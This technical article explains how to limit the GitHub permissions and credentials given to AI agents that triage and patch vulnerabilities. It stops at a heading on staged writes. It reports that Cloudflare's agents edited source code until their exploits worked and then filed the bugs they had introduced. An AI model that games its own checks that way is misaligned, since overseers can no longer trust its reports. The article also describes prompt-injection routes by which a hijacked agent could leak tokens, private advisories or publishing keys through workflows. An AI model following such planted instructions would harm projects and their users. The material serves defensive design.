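# Access controls and credentials for AI agents that find and fix software vulnerabilities

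## How an agent finds, confirms and fixes a vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its owners meant to prevent, such as reading another user's records or overwriting a file on a server. Finding one used to take a specialist, who read the code, guessed where an attacker might get in and built a demonstration to prove it. AI agents now do much of this work. They scan code for flaws, check reports from outsiders, write fixes and propose them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports a total of more than 30 million code changes across more than 30,000 codebases for one such service three months after its launch. All of these jobs require some access to the code and to the site that hosts it, and designers disagree about how to grant that access.

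### Repositories, agents and credentials

Most of the work takes place on GitHub or a similar hosting site. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them, and each recorded change is a commit. A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can work on a change without affecting the main version. The author then proposes adding the change to the main version by opening a pull request, which others can review before somebody merges it. Anyone can report a problem in a public project by opening an issue, which is a message with a discussion thread below it. A CI (continuous integration) workflow is an automated job, such as one on GitHub Actions, that runs when something happens in a repository. A typical one runs the project's tests each time someone opens a pull request.

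An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to complete a task. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness builds the model's input, executes its tool calls and enforces limits, so a request to open a file or run a test has no effect until the harness carries it out. The harness usually executes these calls inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach.

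A credential is a secret, such as a token or key, that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. GitHub accepts a valid token from anyone who presents it, so it matters whether an agent can read one. The persistent concern is prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns of untrusted content that an agent retrieves from the web. Bug reports and source code comments can also contain planted instructions.

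### A bug report about an archive extractor

Suppose a public project includes an archive extractor, a routine that unpacks a zip file into a folder the user chooses. An outsider opens an issue saying that the extractor writes files outside that folder. The claim is plausible because an archive stores a name for each file, and a carelessly written extractor joins that name to the target folder to decide where to write. If the target is `/srv/app/uploads`, such an extractor writes a file named `notes.txt` inside that folder, but it writes one named `../config.yml` to `/srv/app`, because `..` means "one folder up", and overwrites the program's configuration.

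Programmers call this path traversal, and it still occurs in real software. OpenAI lists CVE-2025-35430, a case that allowed arbitrary writes, among the open-source vulnerabilities its agent discovered. A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

The project assigns an agent to the issue to confirm the flaw and fix it. To do this, the agent has to read a report written by a stranger, who may be right, mistaken or hostile.

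### From threat model to pull request

OpenAI's product covers the whole sequence of finding, confirming and fixing a vulnerability. *Introducing Aardvark* presented it in October 2025 as an agent running on the GPT-5 model. In March 2026 OpenAI renamed it Codex Security and built it into Codex, its coding agent, but kept the names of the stages, which are analysis, commit scanning, validation and patching.

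Before a scan starts, OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* has the user choose a repository, a branch, an environment (the settings for the machine on which the code will run) and a history window, which determines how far back the scan goes. According to the product's *FAQ*, the service then makes a temporary copy of the repository inside a container, a sandbox that it deletes when the job ends.

The analysis stage produces a threat model, which describes what the project does, where outside input enters, which parts trust which, and which components carry the most risk. The AI model writes it from the repository, and the user can edit it. The threat model determines what counts as a vulnerability. For example, `../config.yml` is an attack if the extractor unpacks archives that strangers upload, but if it only unpacks archives that the project's own build produced, the same code is a bug that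 matters little to a security team.

The service then searches for vulnerabilities. When a user first connects a repository, it works backwards through the history from the newest commit. After that, it examines new commits as they arrive, comparing each with the rest of the code and with the threat model. The model reads code and writes and runs tests, much as a human researcher would. According to OpenAI, it does not rely on fuzzing, an older technique of feeding a program generated input until something breaks. The service reports each suspected flaw as a finding, with a description, the file and location, the estimated severity, the root cause and a suggested fix.

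An outsider has already found the extractor flaw, so the agent starts with triage, which means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious, and who should handle it. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes a triage workflow that starts from existing advisories, tickets and bug-bounty reports. The agent traces the relevant inputs through the code, looks for checks that already block the attack, and explains whether the evidence supports action, weighs against it or is inconclusive. Triage gives one verdict per finding and does not change the repository. OpenAI treats validation, which can build and run code, as a separate step. For the extractor, the agent would locate the function that joins the names, check whether some caller cleans them first, and find out whether anyone besides the maintainers can supply an archive.

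The agent then tries to trigger the flaw to validate it. Inside the container, it may build the project, and it runs commands or tests while the service records exit codes, output and any resulting files. If the attack works, OpenAI marks the finding as validated. If it fails, the finding stays on the list as unvalidated, with the logs attached so that an engineer can try again. This is the right way to treat a failure, since the cause may be only a library missing from the build.

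The extractor is an easy case. The agent makes a zip file with a single entry named `../outside.txt`, extracts it into an empty folder and checks whether the file appears one level up. Many flaws take much more work to confirm. In GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, researchers had to get a multi-service installation of the chat server Rocket.Chat running before they could prove that one of its login routes accepted any password. An agent with only the source code could have found that bug by reading, as GitHub's did, but could not have demonstrated it.

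The model ranks the likely issues before the service spends time reproducing them. After validation, the user sees a ranked list, including a top ten for the repository. If the user changes a finding's severity, OpenAI can use the correction to update the threat model for later scans. Findings also need to be checked for duplicates. A second outsider may have reported the same helper function in a report about tar files, and one fix would close both issues.

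The patch is a small diff, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. In the original Aardvark design, Codex wrote the patch and Aardvark scanned it before attaching it to the finding. In the later workflow OpenAI describes, the agent also adds, where feasible, a regression test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. If the agent cannot safely write a reliable test, it records the gap in the proof.

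Such a test is good evidence, but it can pass on a bad patch. Suppose the agent repairs the extractor by checking that each file's full destination path begins with `/srv/app/uploads`. The patch blocks the hostile archive's `../outside.txt` entry, so the test passes. But an entry named `../uploads-old/data.txt` is still written outside the uploads folder, because `/srv/app/uploads-old` begins with the same characters. A correct patch compares whole folder names. The test covers only the attack that somebody thought to include, so the patch also needs review.

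The last step is the pull request. Codex Security does not change the repository until a user has looked at the proposed patch and chosen to turn it into a pull request from the finding's page. The project's ordinary review follows. OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin* describes a finding as "an input to review". In a public project, a pull request that describes the extractor flaw reveals it to attackers before users have updated. OpenAI points out that everyone who can see a pull request can also see the findings posted on it.

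### Cloudflare's hunters and GitHub's taskflows

Cloudflare adopted a more elaborate design after a simple one disappointed. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company first told a general coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. Cloudflare estimates that one such session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line repository before the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, fills up. The compression that follows can discard earlier findings.

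Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the replacement. Three research agents work in parallel to produce an architecture document. Hunter agents then search for vulnerabilities, typically about fifty at a time, each with one class of attack and a hint about where to look. For example, one hunter might look only for path traversal in the code that imports archives. Hunters can compile fragments of the program and attack them in a sandbox. Before filing a report, a hunter must name the attacker and the boundary that the attack crosses. This rule excludes reports in which no boundary is crossed, such as a report that someone with write access to a database can write to it.

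A separate validator then tries to disprove the finding. It works from a different prompt and cannot file findings of its own. Cloudflare had seen agents edit the source code until their exploit worked and then report the bug they had created, so each confirmed finding must come with a test that runs against the unmodified code. Other agents queue new hunts in areas that earlier hunts covered thinly. When a flaw is in a shared library, a tracer checks whether an attacker's input can reach it through the other repositories that use the library.

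Findings that pass validation go to a second system, which runs on a different model. It merges duplicates, judges whether an attacker could reach each flaw in production, and prepares the fix. The first system validated 12,057 of 20,799 raw candidates, and findings from another harness raised the total to 13,841. The second system then removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that were low-risk or belonged to another repository, which left 7,245 for engineers. These figures measure how much the systems filter out, not how many flaws engineers confirmed. Cloudflare declines to estimate how many bugs it misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase.

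GitHub Security Lab, the hosting company's research team, built a lighter system. Its taskflows are text files that list tasks for a model. A program runs the tasks in order and passes results between them through a database. In the early tasks, the model divides a repository into components and records, for each one, where untrusted input enters and what an ordinary user can do. It then suggests the kinds of flaw each component is likely to contain, but is explicitly told not to check them yet. In the audit stage, the model starts from a fresh context and treats the suggestions as unverified. It must give a file, a line number and a realistic attack for any flaw it reports, and is told that finding nothing is an acceptable result. People reproduce the findings by hand after the taskflows end.

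The model suggested 1,003 issues across some 40 repositories. The audit stage upheld 139, which came to 91 after the team merged duplicates. (Path traversal accounted for 61 of the suggestions and 10 of the 139.) The team then examined all 91 and could not reproduce 20, judged 52 too minor to report, and kept 19. Because people made the final judgement, this tally is a better guide to quality than Cloudflare's, though the design never runs the attack before a person sees the finding. The 52 minor findings were real, so running an exploit would not have removed them, but a better sense of what matters to the project might have. GitHub later tried an extra filtering task, which removed roughly half of the low-severity results but also downgraded a couple of borderline ones that the team had reported.

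### What ordinary code fixes and what the model decides

None of these systems leaves the model to run the whole process. The split is easiest to see in Cloudflare's harness:

| Step | Ordinary code | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Saves the result under the repository and stage | Maps the architecture and invents attack classes specific to the project |
| Search | Queues tasks, resumes after a crash, caps the number of tasks per repository | Chooses what to read, build and attack, and when to start a sibling agent on a side lead |
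| Confirmation | Checks that the files in the finding exist and that its patch and test parse | Writes the proof; a second agent tries to refute it |
| Duplicates | Indexes files, functions and rare words to draw up a short list | Decides whether one fix would close several findings |
| Repair | Runs the test before and after, and blocks the commit if the test still fails | Writes the patch and fits it to the project's style |

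A human reviews the branch, and the agent that prepares the fix never merges it. Cloudflare had earlier let a model write its own patches, and a few that went out fixed the original bug but broke something else.

In GitHub's taskflows, a text file sets the order of the tasks and the loop over components, and the model does the rest. Codex Security has fixed stages and a fixed container, and it automatically records what each command returns. The model chooses what to read and try.

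The division of work between agents and conventional programs can change quickly. In May 2026 an agent wrote Cloudflare's reports and submitted them to a database, but by June a script wrote them. Getting agents to use conventional programs is harder. Cloudflare connected Semgrep, which scans code for fixed patterns, but the hunter agents never called it in a month of runs.

Whether a script or an agent handles a step also affects how safely that step can be given a credential. A script that copies a report into a database can hold a credential without exposing it to prompt injection, though the script may have other bugs. An agent that reads the same report may follow instructions planted in it, which could lead it to leak or misuse the credential.

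### Two choices about access

The designer of an agent that works on the extractor has to decide how the agent gets its information. With pre-arranged context, trusted software collects the issue text, the code at a particular commit, the project's settings and any similar earlier issues, and puts them in the sandbox before the agent starts. Alternatively, the agent can fetch information as needed while it works, for example by searching old issues or following a link to a zip library's documentation.

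OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex in the cloud has network access during a setup phase, which installs the software the project depends on, and that the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. Cloudflare's judging agent, by contrast, searches the company's wiki, ticket system and configuration files to find out whether a flaw matters in production. Cloudflare also has a halfway arrangement, in which a hunter or validator that lacks a tool or file writes a request to a "wishlist" and the harness reruns the task once a human has supplied the missing item. When Cloudflare published its account, the agents had written to the list 25,472 times across 128 repositories.

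The designer must also decide what credential the agent can use. It may have none. It may have a short-lived credential, issued for one task or job and expiring within minutes or hours. It may instead work through a credential proxy, a trusted program outside its environment that adds the credential to its requests so that the agent never sees it. OpenAI recommends this kind of proxy for third-party services. Or the agent may have a persistent credential, which it can reuse after the task ends.

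How an agent gets its context and which credentials it holds are separate decisions. An agent can be sealed with no token or connected with standing keys, but other combinations are possible. For example, anyone can read the issues of a public project, so an agent with a network connection and no token can look up earlier reports about the extractor. An agent can also have its context arranged in advance and still hold a persistent credential. When a developer runs Codex Security from the command line on a laptop, the code is already on disk and the agent doesn't need to fetch anything. But the scan uses the developer's own operating-system permissions and does not pause for approval. OpenAI tells users to remove unrelated credentials from the environment first, and a developer who forgets accidentally gives the agent a persistent credential.

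An agent's access can also differ from one step to the next, because reading a repository and changing it are separate permissions. OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* includes a sample CI workflow with two jobs. The job that runs the agent can only read the repository, and the step that fetches the code leaves no GitHub credential in the copy. A second job, which contains no model, has permission to comment and posts the agent's review. This is close to a staged write, in which the agent proposes a change and separate trusted software checks it and carries it out, but the second job posts the first job's text without checking it.

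Withholding a credential limits what an agent can do once somebody has misled it. Pre-arranging the agent's context limits its exposure to hostile text from outside the bundle it is given, but not to hostile text inside it. For the extractor, that text would be in the issue itself, which reaches the agent whether trusted software copies it into the sandbox or the agent fetches it.

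## The permissions each step needs

GitHub divides access to a repository into about thirty permissions. Each covers one kind of object, such as code or issues. Most have two levels, read and write, and write includes read.

Going from a bug report to a proposed fix requires five GitHub repository permissions. Contents covers files, branches and commits. Issues and Pull requests cover what their names suggest. Repository security advisories covers the records in which maintainers describe a vulnerability privately before they announce it. Metadata covers basic facts about the repository, and the table leaves it out because GitHub always requires it at the read level.

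| Step | Least permission | What the same permission also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read code and its history | Contents (read); none if the repository is public | Reading every branch |
| Run code in a sandbox | None | Nothing on GitHub |
| Read issues | Issues (read); none if the repository is public | Reading every issue |
| Label an issue | Issues (write) | Commenting on any issue, closing it or reassigning it |
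| Write to one branch | Contents (write) | Writing to every branch that no rule protects, and merging pull requests |
| Open a pull request | Pull requests (write) | Reviewing and approving other pull requests |
| Read unpublished advisories | Repository security advisories (read) | Reading every advisory that the token's owner can see |
| Draft an advisory | Repository security advisories (write) | Publishing it |

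GitHub documents the permission required for each call to its API, the interface that programs use instead of the website. For example, GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests* states that listing pull requests requires the Pull requests (read) permission, but that listing those of a public repository requires no token. GitHub's reply to each call also lists the permissions required, so a designer can find the minimum by starting with none and adding permissions as calls fail.

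Running the extractor in a sandbox requires no GitHub permission, because the code is already in the sandbox. If the build needs a private package, the trusted software that prepares the sandbox can fetch it before the agent starts.

For labelling, GitHub can limit the account as well as the token. GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* announced a triage role, whose holders can open and close issues and pull requests but cannot write code. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token never gives its owner more access than the owner already has. A bot account with the triage role therefore cannot change the extractor, even if its token has Contents (write).

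### Permissions that no step needs

An agent can do all of this work without merging pull requests, editing CI workflows, changing repository settings or publishing packages. The designer can withhold the permissions for workflows, settings and packages. Merging is harder to prevent because GitHub has no separate permission for it. The API call that merges a pull request requires Contents (write), which the agent already has if it pushes its own branch.

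Product documentation can mislead a designer on this point. Nirmata's *GitHub App Permissions*, which covers a product that opens pull requests to fix policy violations, lists merging under Pull requests. A designer who relied on that list might withhold Pull requests (write) to prevent an agent from merging, but the agent could still merge.

GitHub separates CI workflows from other code by requiring Workflows (write), in addition to Contents (write), to change any file in the `.github/workflows` folder. An agent needs this permission only when the vulnerability is in a workflow file. Avrea, a company whose product edits such files, sensibly limits the permission to tokens for pull requests that change a workflow, according to its *GitHub App Permissions*.

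Users can easily grant Workflows (write) by accident. GitHub publishes links that fill in the form for a new token, and the link labelled "Update code and open a pull request" selects Workflows (write) along with the two permissions the job requires. The form's description field includes an instruction to remove Workflows (write) if it isn't needed, but a hurried user may miss it.

The Administration permission covers a repository's settings, including its branch protection rules. Arnica, a security company, requests it so that its product can manage who has access to a repository, although the company plans to remove this feature, according to its *GitHub App Permissions*. An agent that repairs an archive extractor has no comparable reason to request it. The agent also doesn't need permission to publish packages, because the maintainers release a new version only after merging the fix.

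### Where the permissions are too coarse

GitHub's Contents (write) permission applies to the whole repository and can't be limited to a single branch. An agent that can create a branch called `fix-extractor` can therefore also push to the main branch unless another control prevents it.

Branch rules have to set the remaining limits on where the agent can push. An administrator can require a reviewed pull request for every change to the main branch, and can restrict who creates or updates other branches. The restriction might exempt branches whose names begin with `agent/` so that the agent can push its fix. Tags, which mark released versions, need their own rule because Contents (write) covers them too, and many projects automatically publish a package when a new version tag appears.

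*Feedback on proposed workaround to GitHub feature limitations on Triager role*, a discussion on the Python project's forum, proposes the same method for human volunteers. The triage role did not let them tidy up other people's comments or mark a pull request as a draft. The proposal was to give them the much broader write role, then change the branch rules so that only the teams that already had write access could push, merge or create branches. This should work for agents too, but safety then depends on those rules staying in place. An administrator who switches them off to solve an unrelated problem also gives every triager or agent the right to change the code.

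Withholding Workflows (write) stops the agent from creating a new CI job, but not from changing what an existing one runs. A workflow file usually calls scripts stored elsewhere in the repository, such as the project's tests, and the agent can edit those with Contents (write).

The "Pull requests (write)" permission has a similar problem because it also covers reviews. *GitHub has to change* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a bot account that needs write access to open pull requests and can therefore approve them too. The author worries that a colleague could nag the bot into approving a change that needs a human's attention. Rules about whose approval counts can prevent this, though the author finds them absurdly cumbersome to set up.

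*GitHub · Authentication*, a third-party guide to what each permission covers, lists reading, drafting, updating and publishing security advisories under a single permission, so an agent that can save a draft can also make the vulnerability public. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository security advisories*, listing one repository's advisories requires read access, but listing those of a whole organization, the type of account a company uses to own its repositories, requires write access. An agent that looks for duplicates across a company should therefore query each repository in turn, so that it can search without permission to publish.

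### Five kinds of token

An agent uses a permission by presenting a token. GitHub's documentation describes four kinds of token for use on GitHub and a separate arrangement for reaching outside cloud services.

| Token | Available limits | Lifetime | Identity | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Broad scopes, with no choice of repositories | No expiry unless the user or an administrator sets one | The user who created it | The user deletes it |
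| Fine-grained personal access token | One owner, chosen repositories, individual permissions | 1 to 366 days, or no expiry | The user who created it | The user deletes it, or the organization revokes it |
| GitHub App installation token | Chosen repositories and permissions, within those the app has | 1 hour | The app | It expires, or the app revokes it early |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The workflow's own repository, with permissions set in the workflow | One job, up to 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 on the project's own | An app that GitHub installs on the repository | It expires with the job |
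| Cloud credential obtained through OIDC | The cloud role, for chosen repositories, branches or environments | One job at most | The workflow | The customer changes the cloud's trust policy, which blocks new credentials |

A personal access token works much like a password. A classic token can access every repository its owner can, which may be hundreds for a developer at a large company. GitHub recommends using fine-grained tokens instead where possible. Users can create either kind without an expiry date, though GitHub removes personal tokens that haven't been used for a year. GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) describes policies that let company administrators set a maximum lifetime of 1 to 366 days, separately for each kind. Anyone who finds a leaked personal token can ask GitHub to revoke it. According to GitHub's *Token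 expiration and revocation*, nobody can restore a revoked token.

GitHub attributes whatever an agent does with a personal token to the token's owner. Micah Lee's *Sandboxing coding agents* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Lee gives each sandbox a fine-grained token for one repository, sets the author of the agent's commits to "Micah Lee (agent)", and has the agent sign them with its own key. He registers that key with GitHub only for signing, because registering it for authentication would let the agent reach every repository his account can reach.

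Fine-grained tokens do not support everything an agent might do, so some agents need classic tokens instead. Fine-grained tokens do not work with GitHub's package service, and a user cannot use one to contribute to a public project without being a member of it. Non-members usually contribute by copying the project into their own account (a fork), changing the copy and opening a pull request from there. An agent that works this way needs a classic token, though it needs no write access to the original code. The sensible precaution is to use a separate bot account that owns only such forks, since the token cannot access anything the account cannot. GitHub also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens, so creating one by hand for every task is impractical.

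For automation, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, a program registered with the site that has its own permissions. Software that holds the app's private key can request an installation token, which expires after one hour. The software can limit the token to a list of up to 500 repositories and a subset of the app's permissions. Both limits are optional, and if neither is set, the token has all the access the app has. The private key does not expire with the token, and whoever holds it can request more tokens, so it should never enter the agent's sandbox.

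Unlike a personal token, an installation token is also not limited by a user's permissions. GitHub restricts an app acting for a user to what both the app and the user may do, but it checks only the app's permissions when the app acts as itself. A developer who can only read a repository may therefore be able to start an agent that can write to it.

The designer may not need to arrange a token for an agent that runs inside a CI workflow. At the start of each job, GitHub creates an installation token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, that works only on the workflow's own repository and expires when the job ends. In version 3.18 of GitHub's server edition, a push made with this token does not start another workflow. This prevents endless loops, but the project's tests may not run on the agent's fix until somebody starts them. GitHub's own agentic workflows, which run agents as CI jobs, used to require a personal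 token. Vazquez-Elsayed reports in *GitHub Dropped PAT Auth for Agents* that they can now use `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

Agents that need access to a cloud provider, for example to check whether a company's servers run the vulnerable code, can use OpenID Connect (OIDC). The older method is to store a long-lived cloud key in the repository's settings. With OIDC, the job requests a signed identity token from GitHub that states where the job comes from. ScrambleID's *GitHub Actions OIDC Federation Across Clouds* describes how the cloud provider checks the token's signature, issuer and intended recipient, and whether the job's origin matches a pattern, such as a particular branch. The provider then issues its own credential, which is valid for a single job, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect*.

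The job needs the `id-token: write` permission. Despite the word "write", GitHub explains that this only lets the job request the identity token and does not let it change anything. The role that the cloud provider assigns determines what the job can access. If that role can read every customer database, an attacker who misleads the agent may be able to read them all within a few minutes.

### Unpublished findings

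An agent with read-only access cannot damage the code, but it can still endanger the code's users by leaking what it reads. An unpublished GitHub advisory can list the affected package, the vulnerable versions, the severity and even the vulnerable functions, which would give an attacker most of what they need to find the bug.

GitHub shows unpublished advisories only to a repository's administrators and security managers, and to any collaborators they have added to an advisory. An agent with the Repository security advisories (read) permission can also see them. It can then leak what it reads without any write permission on GitHub, since a single web request to an attacker's server is enough. Read access to Code scanning alerts carries the same risk because it exposes flaws that automated tools have reported. Read access to Secret scanning alerts does too, because it exposes passwords and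 keys that developers have committed by mistake, some of which may still work.

Triage makes this risk hard to avoid, because deciding whether the extractor report is new requires comparing it with reports that are still private. An agent that makes this comparison reads a stranger's text and the private reports in the same session. If it can also post replies, instructions planted in the issue could make it reveal those reports. It is safer to give the comparison to an agent that has no network connection and can return only "duplicate" or "new".

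The agent's findings need protection too, even if it worked without a token on public code. An attacker could run a similar agent on the same code, but stealing the findings would save them the money spent on the search and the work of sorting through candidates, most of which turn out to be false or trivial. A validated finding also comes with a test that triggers the flaw. The loss is greater with private code, because an outsider could not have searched it at all. Cloudflare's queue of 7,245 findings would be worth stealing even if its engineers later rejected many of them.

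Vendors restrict who can see findings inside their products. OpenAI's *Codex Security* explains how administrators at large customers can limit the service to particular roles or groups. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, requires a higher level of access to run a full scan than to view security results. On GitHub, maintainers can prepare a fix in a private fork attached to the security advisory, so they don't have to describe the flaw in a public pull request.

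### What products request

The help pages for Codex Security, OpenHands (a toolkit for building software agents) and CodeRabbit's security product do not list GitHub permissions, but what each product does implies a minimum. All three have to read code, which requires Contents (read) on a private repository. Any that pushes a fix and opens a pull request needs Contents (write) and Pull requests (write) for that step.

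Tools differ in when they need write access. Codex Security opens a pull request only when a user asks for one, so it could do all of its scanning with read access. OpenHands describes an example application in which the agent scans a repository and automatically opens pull requests with fixes, which the user then reviews and merges. That agent needs write access throughout the run, unless separate software opens the pull requests. The application also accepts reports from other scanners, so it can skip the search for flaws, but opening the pull requests still requires write access.

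CodeRabbit can scan code already in the repository and offers to fix some of the problems it finds. It can also post a security check on each pull request, which requires permission to report a result. This check is off by default and blocks a merge only if the customer separately sets the hosting site to enforce it. A customer who only wants a list of findings therefore has little reason to grant write access to the code.

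Vendors and developers that do publish their permissions request much the same ones. Nirmata requests read and write access to Contents, Pull requests and Issues. *Sandboxing coding agents* gives an agent the same three and adds read access to Actions and Commit statuses, which should let it see whether the project's tests passed. Lee reports that none of his agents has needed more. This is one developer's experience, but it fits the table above. An agent that never labels or answers issues could do without write access to Issues.

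Anthropic's *Security* (2025) states that the company's Claude app for GitHub used the same three permissions but also requested Discussions, Actions, Checks and Workflows for features that the company planned to add. Requesting these early spares customers a second approval, but it lets the app edit CI workflows before it needs to. The convenience is small, because an app can request more permissions at any time. GitHub then asks the account's owner to approve them, and the app keeps working with its old permissions until the owner agrees.

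OX Security, another vendor, promises that its app writes to a repository only after an explicit action in the company's interface. This helps prevent mistakes, but the company's software enforces the rule, not GitHub, so an attacker who obtained one of the app's tokens could make any write that the token's permissions allow.

### Permissions for the archive extractor

The project in the running example is public, so the agent can confirm the flaw without a GitHub token. It downloads the code, reads the issue and runs the hostile zip file in its sandbox. If the repository were private, the agent would need Contents (read), Issues (read) and Metadata (read). Marking the issue as confirmed would require Issues (write), unless the agent uses a staged write, where it only returns its verdict and a script applies the label.

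To push the fix and open a pull request, the agent needs Contents (write), Pull requests (write) and Metadata (read). If the project uses a GitHub App, trusted software can request a suitable token once the patch is ready. Supposing that the repository is called `archive-tools`, the body of the request is short:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["archive-tools"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
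    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

The token works on one repository for one hour. A branch rule confines the agent to branches whose names begin with `agent/`, and the main branch accepts only changes that a human has approved. If the agent also finds the same flaw in the project's code for tar files, and that instance has not been publicly reported, it should not mention it in the pull request. Filing a draft advisory requires the "Repository security advisories" (write) permission, which would also let the agent publish the draft, so it is better for a script or a maintainer to file it.

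If the issue contains planted instructions and the agent follows them, the token above lets it push malicious code to its own branch and describe that code misleadingly in a pull request. A person still has to approve the change before it reaches users. The agent could also alter a script that the project's tests call, which would give it any secrets the test job receives. In a well-run project, that job should receive few secrets.

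Adding Workflows (write) to the token removes most of this protection. The agent could push a branch containing a new workflow that runs on every push. GitHub would run it from that branch before any review or merge, and the workflow could read any secret available to the repository's CI jobs. If one of these secrets is the key that publishes the project's package, the workflow could send it to the attacker, who could then release a compromised extractor to every user, even though the agent never had permission to publish.

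## The case for pre-arranged context and no credential

An agent that handles bug reports has to read text from strangers, and nobody has a reliable way to stop instructions planted in that text from hijacking it. A designer who accepts this should assume that an attacker will eventually succeed, and give the agent nothing worth stealing and no way to change anything directly. Without a credential, the agent cannot leak one, and if it can only return a patch file, it cannot push to the main branch even when it follows a planted instruction to do so.

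Narrowing an agent's permissions is less protective than giving it no credential, because a token that can push a fix is only as safe as the project's branch rules. An agent without a credential can instead write a patch file, which has no effect until other software applies it.

Filtering out hostile text is also less effective. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes how attackers reword their instructions, split them across several fields or bury them in harmless text. If a maintainer tightens the filter in response, it starts to block legitimate reports.

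*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in CI workflows, adopts the programmer Simon Willison's view that an agent is open to attack when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A triage agent has to read untrusted content, so the designer has to remove the private data or the outside communication. Giving the agent only pre-arranged context and no credential can remove both.

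### The pure form

In the pure form, all of the agent's context is pre-arranged. For the archive extractor, that includes the code, the issue, the project's tests and the libraries the build needs. Trusted software then cuts the sandbox off from the network and starts the agent. The agent reads, builds and tests as it likes, leaves its result in an agreed file and stops.

For triage, ordinary code can accept one of four answers from the agent, such as "confirmed", "not reproduced", "duplicate" and "needs a person", and reject anything else. An attacker who fully controls the agent can still falsify the verdict, but a choice among four answers carries only two bits of information per run, whereas a free-text comment could carry a whole private report.

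To repair a vulnerability, the agent produces a patch file and a test. A separate job with no model checks the patch, then uses its own token to put the patch on a new branch and open a pull request. This job must treat the patch as text. If it ran the patched tests while holding the token, hostile code in the patch could read the token, which would defeat the purpose of separating the jobs. GitHub calls a similar mistake, in which a privileged workflow runs code from an outsider's fork, a "pwn request".

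A fixed bundle also makes the agent's work easier to check. A maintainer can review everything the agent will read, and can later give the same bundle to another model to see whether it reaches the same verdict.

Some existing agents work partly this way. According to GitHub, its Security Lab's agent triages alerts from a code scanner, and the program around the model inserts each alert's details into a prompt template. OpenAI's Codex is another example, since it is offline by default when it runs in the cloud.

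### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as CI jobs, is a large product built on the same principles, though it relaxes one of them. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the technical preview to February 2026, the public preview to June and the general release to 28 October. Its advertised uses include security work. In the June announcement from GitHub (2026), an executive at Marks & Spencer lists fixing vulnerabilities among the jobs that the retailer's workflows cover.

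A project maintainer describes the task in ordinary English in a text file, with a block of settings at the top. A compiler turns the file into a standard CI workflow and rejects unsafe settings. In strict mode, the default, it does not allow the agent's job any write permission.

GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, sets out the threat model. All the steps in an ordinary CI job trust one another, and keys are stored in environment variables and configuration files that any process on the machine can read. This suits scripts, whose behaviour their authors know in advance. But a hijacked agent with a shell could find the keys and post them in a public issue. GitHub therefore assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the channels it has.

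GitHub's *Security Architecture* goes further and assumes that an attacker may run arbitrary code inside the agent's container. It leaves some attacks out of scope, including covert channels, in which a program leaks information indirectly, such as through the timing of its requests.

The defences form three layers:

- **Substrate.** The virtual machine, its operating system and the containers keep the agent apart from the programs that hold keys.
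- **Configuration.** The settings determine which programs run, what each can connect to and which container receives which token.
- **Planning.** The compiler divides the run into stages and determines what each stage can pass to the next.

The layers guard against different failures. GitHub warns that the upper layers may not hold if the agent escapes from its container. Even if the container holds, the planning layer cannot correct an author's mistake of giving the agent too powerful a token, but it can confine a hijacked agent to its own stage and the files it passes on.

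### The agent's container

The agent runs in a container on a private network, and a firewall limits its web traffic to listed domains. If a project lists Python's package index, the agent can install a library from it, but a request to an attacker's server fails.

The agent also needs a key for the language model it runs on. A separate container acts as a credential proxy, holding that key and forwarding the agent's requests. GitHub cautions that this proxy is no barrier to other code inside the agent's container. A hostile build script could not read the key, but it could presumably use the model at the project's expense. The default spending cap, which Rojas gives as $10 per run, limits the loss.

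Getting the project to build is harder. Coding agents need compilers, interpreters and scripts, and GitHub decided against reinstalling them all in the container, partly because the firewall would then have to allow more domains. Instead, it gives the agent read-only access to the host machine's files, covers selected folders with empty ones and confines the agent to that view. A key that an earlier step left in an uncovered folder would still be readable. GitHub's architecture document describes a version that exposes only some system folders but gives the agent read and write access to the home folder, where many command-line tools store their keys.

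### Live reading without a token

The agent reaches GitHub through a gateway in another container. The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, and only the gateway has the keys for the tools it starts. One of these tools is a read-only GitHub server, which lets the agent read issues, list commits and search code while it works.

GitHub's design therefore keeps the token away from the agent without arranging all the context in advance. An agent working on the extractor can look up an old issue that nobody thought to include. But an attacker can plant instructions in any issue the agent might open, and a maintainer cannot review beforehand what the agent will read, the way they could with a fixed bundle.

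The March article aims for agents with no access to secrets. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, is slightly looser. It allows the agent's processes a read-level token but requires every write credential to stay in later jobs. A leaked read token matters little for a public repository, but it could expose a private repository's code until the token expires.

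### Staged writes

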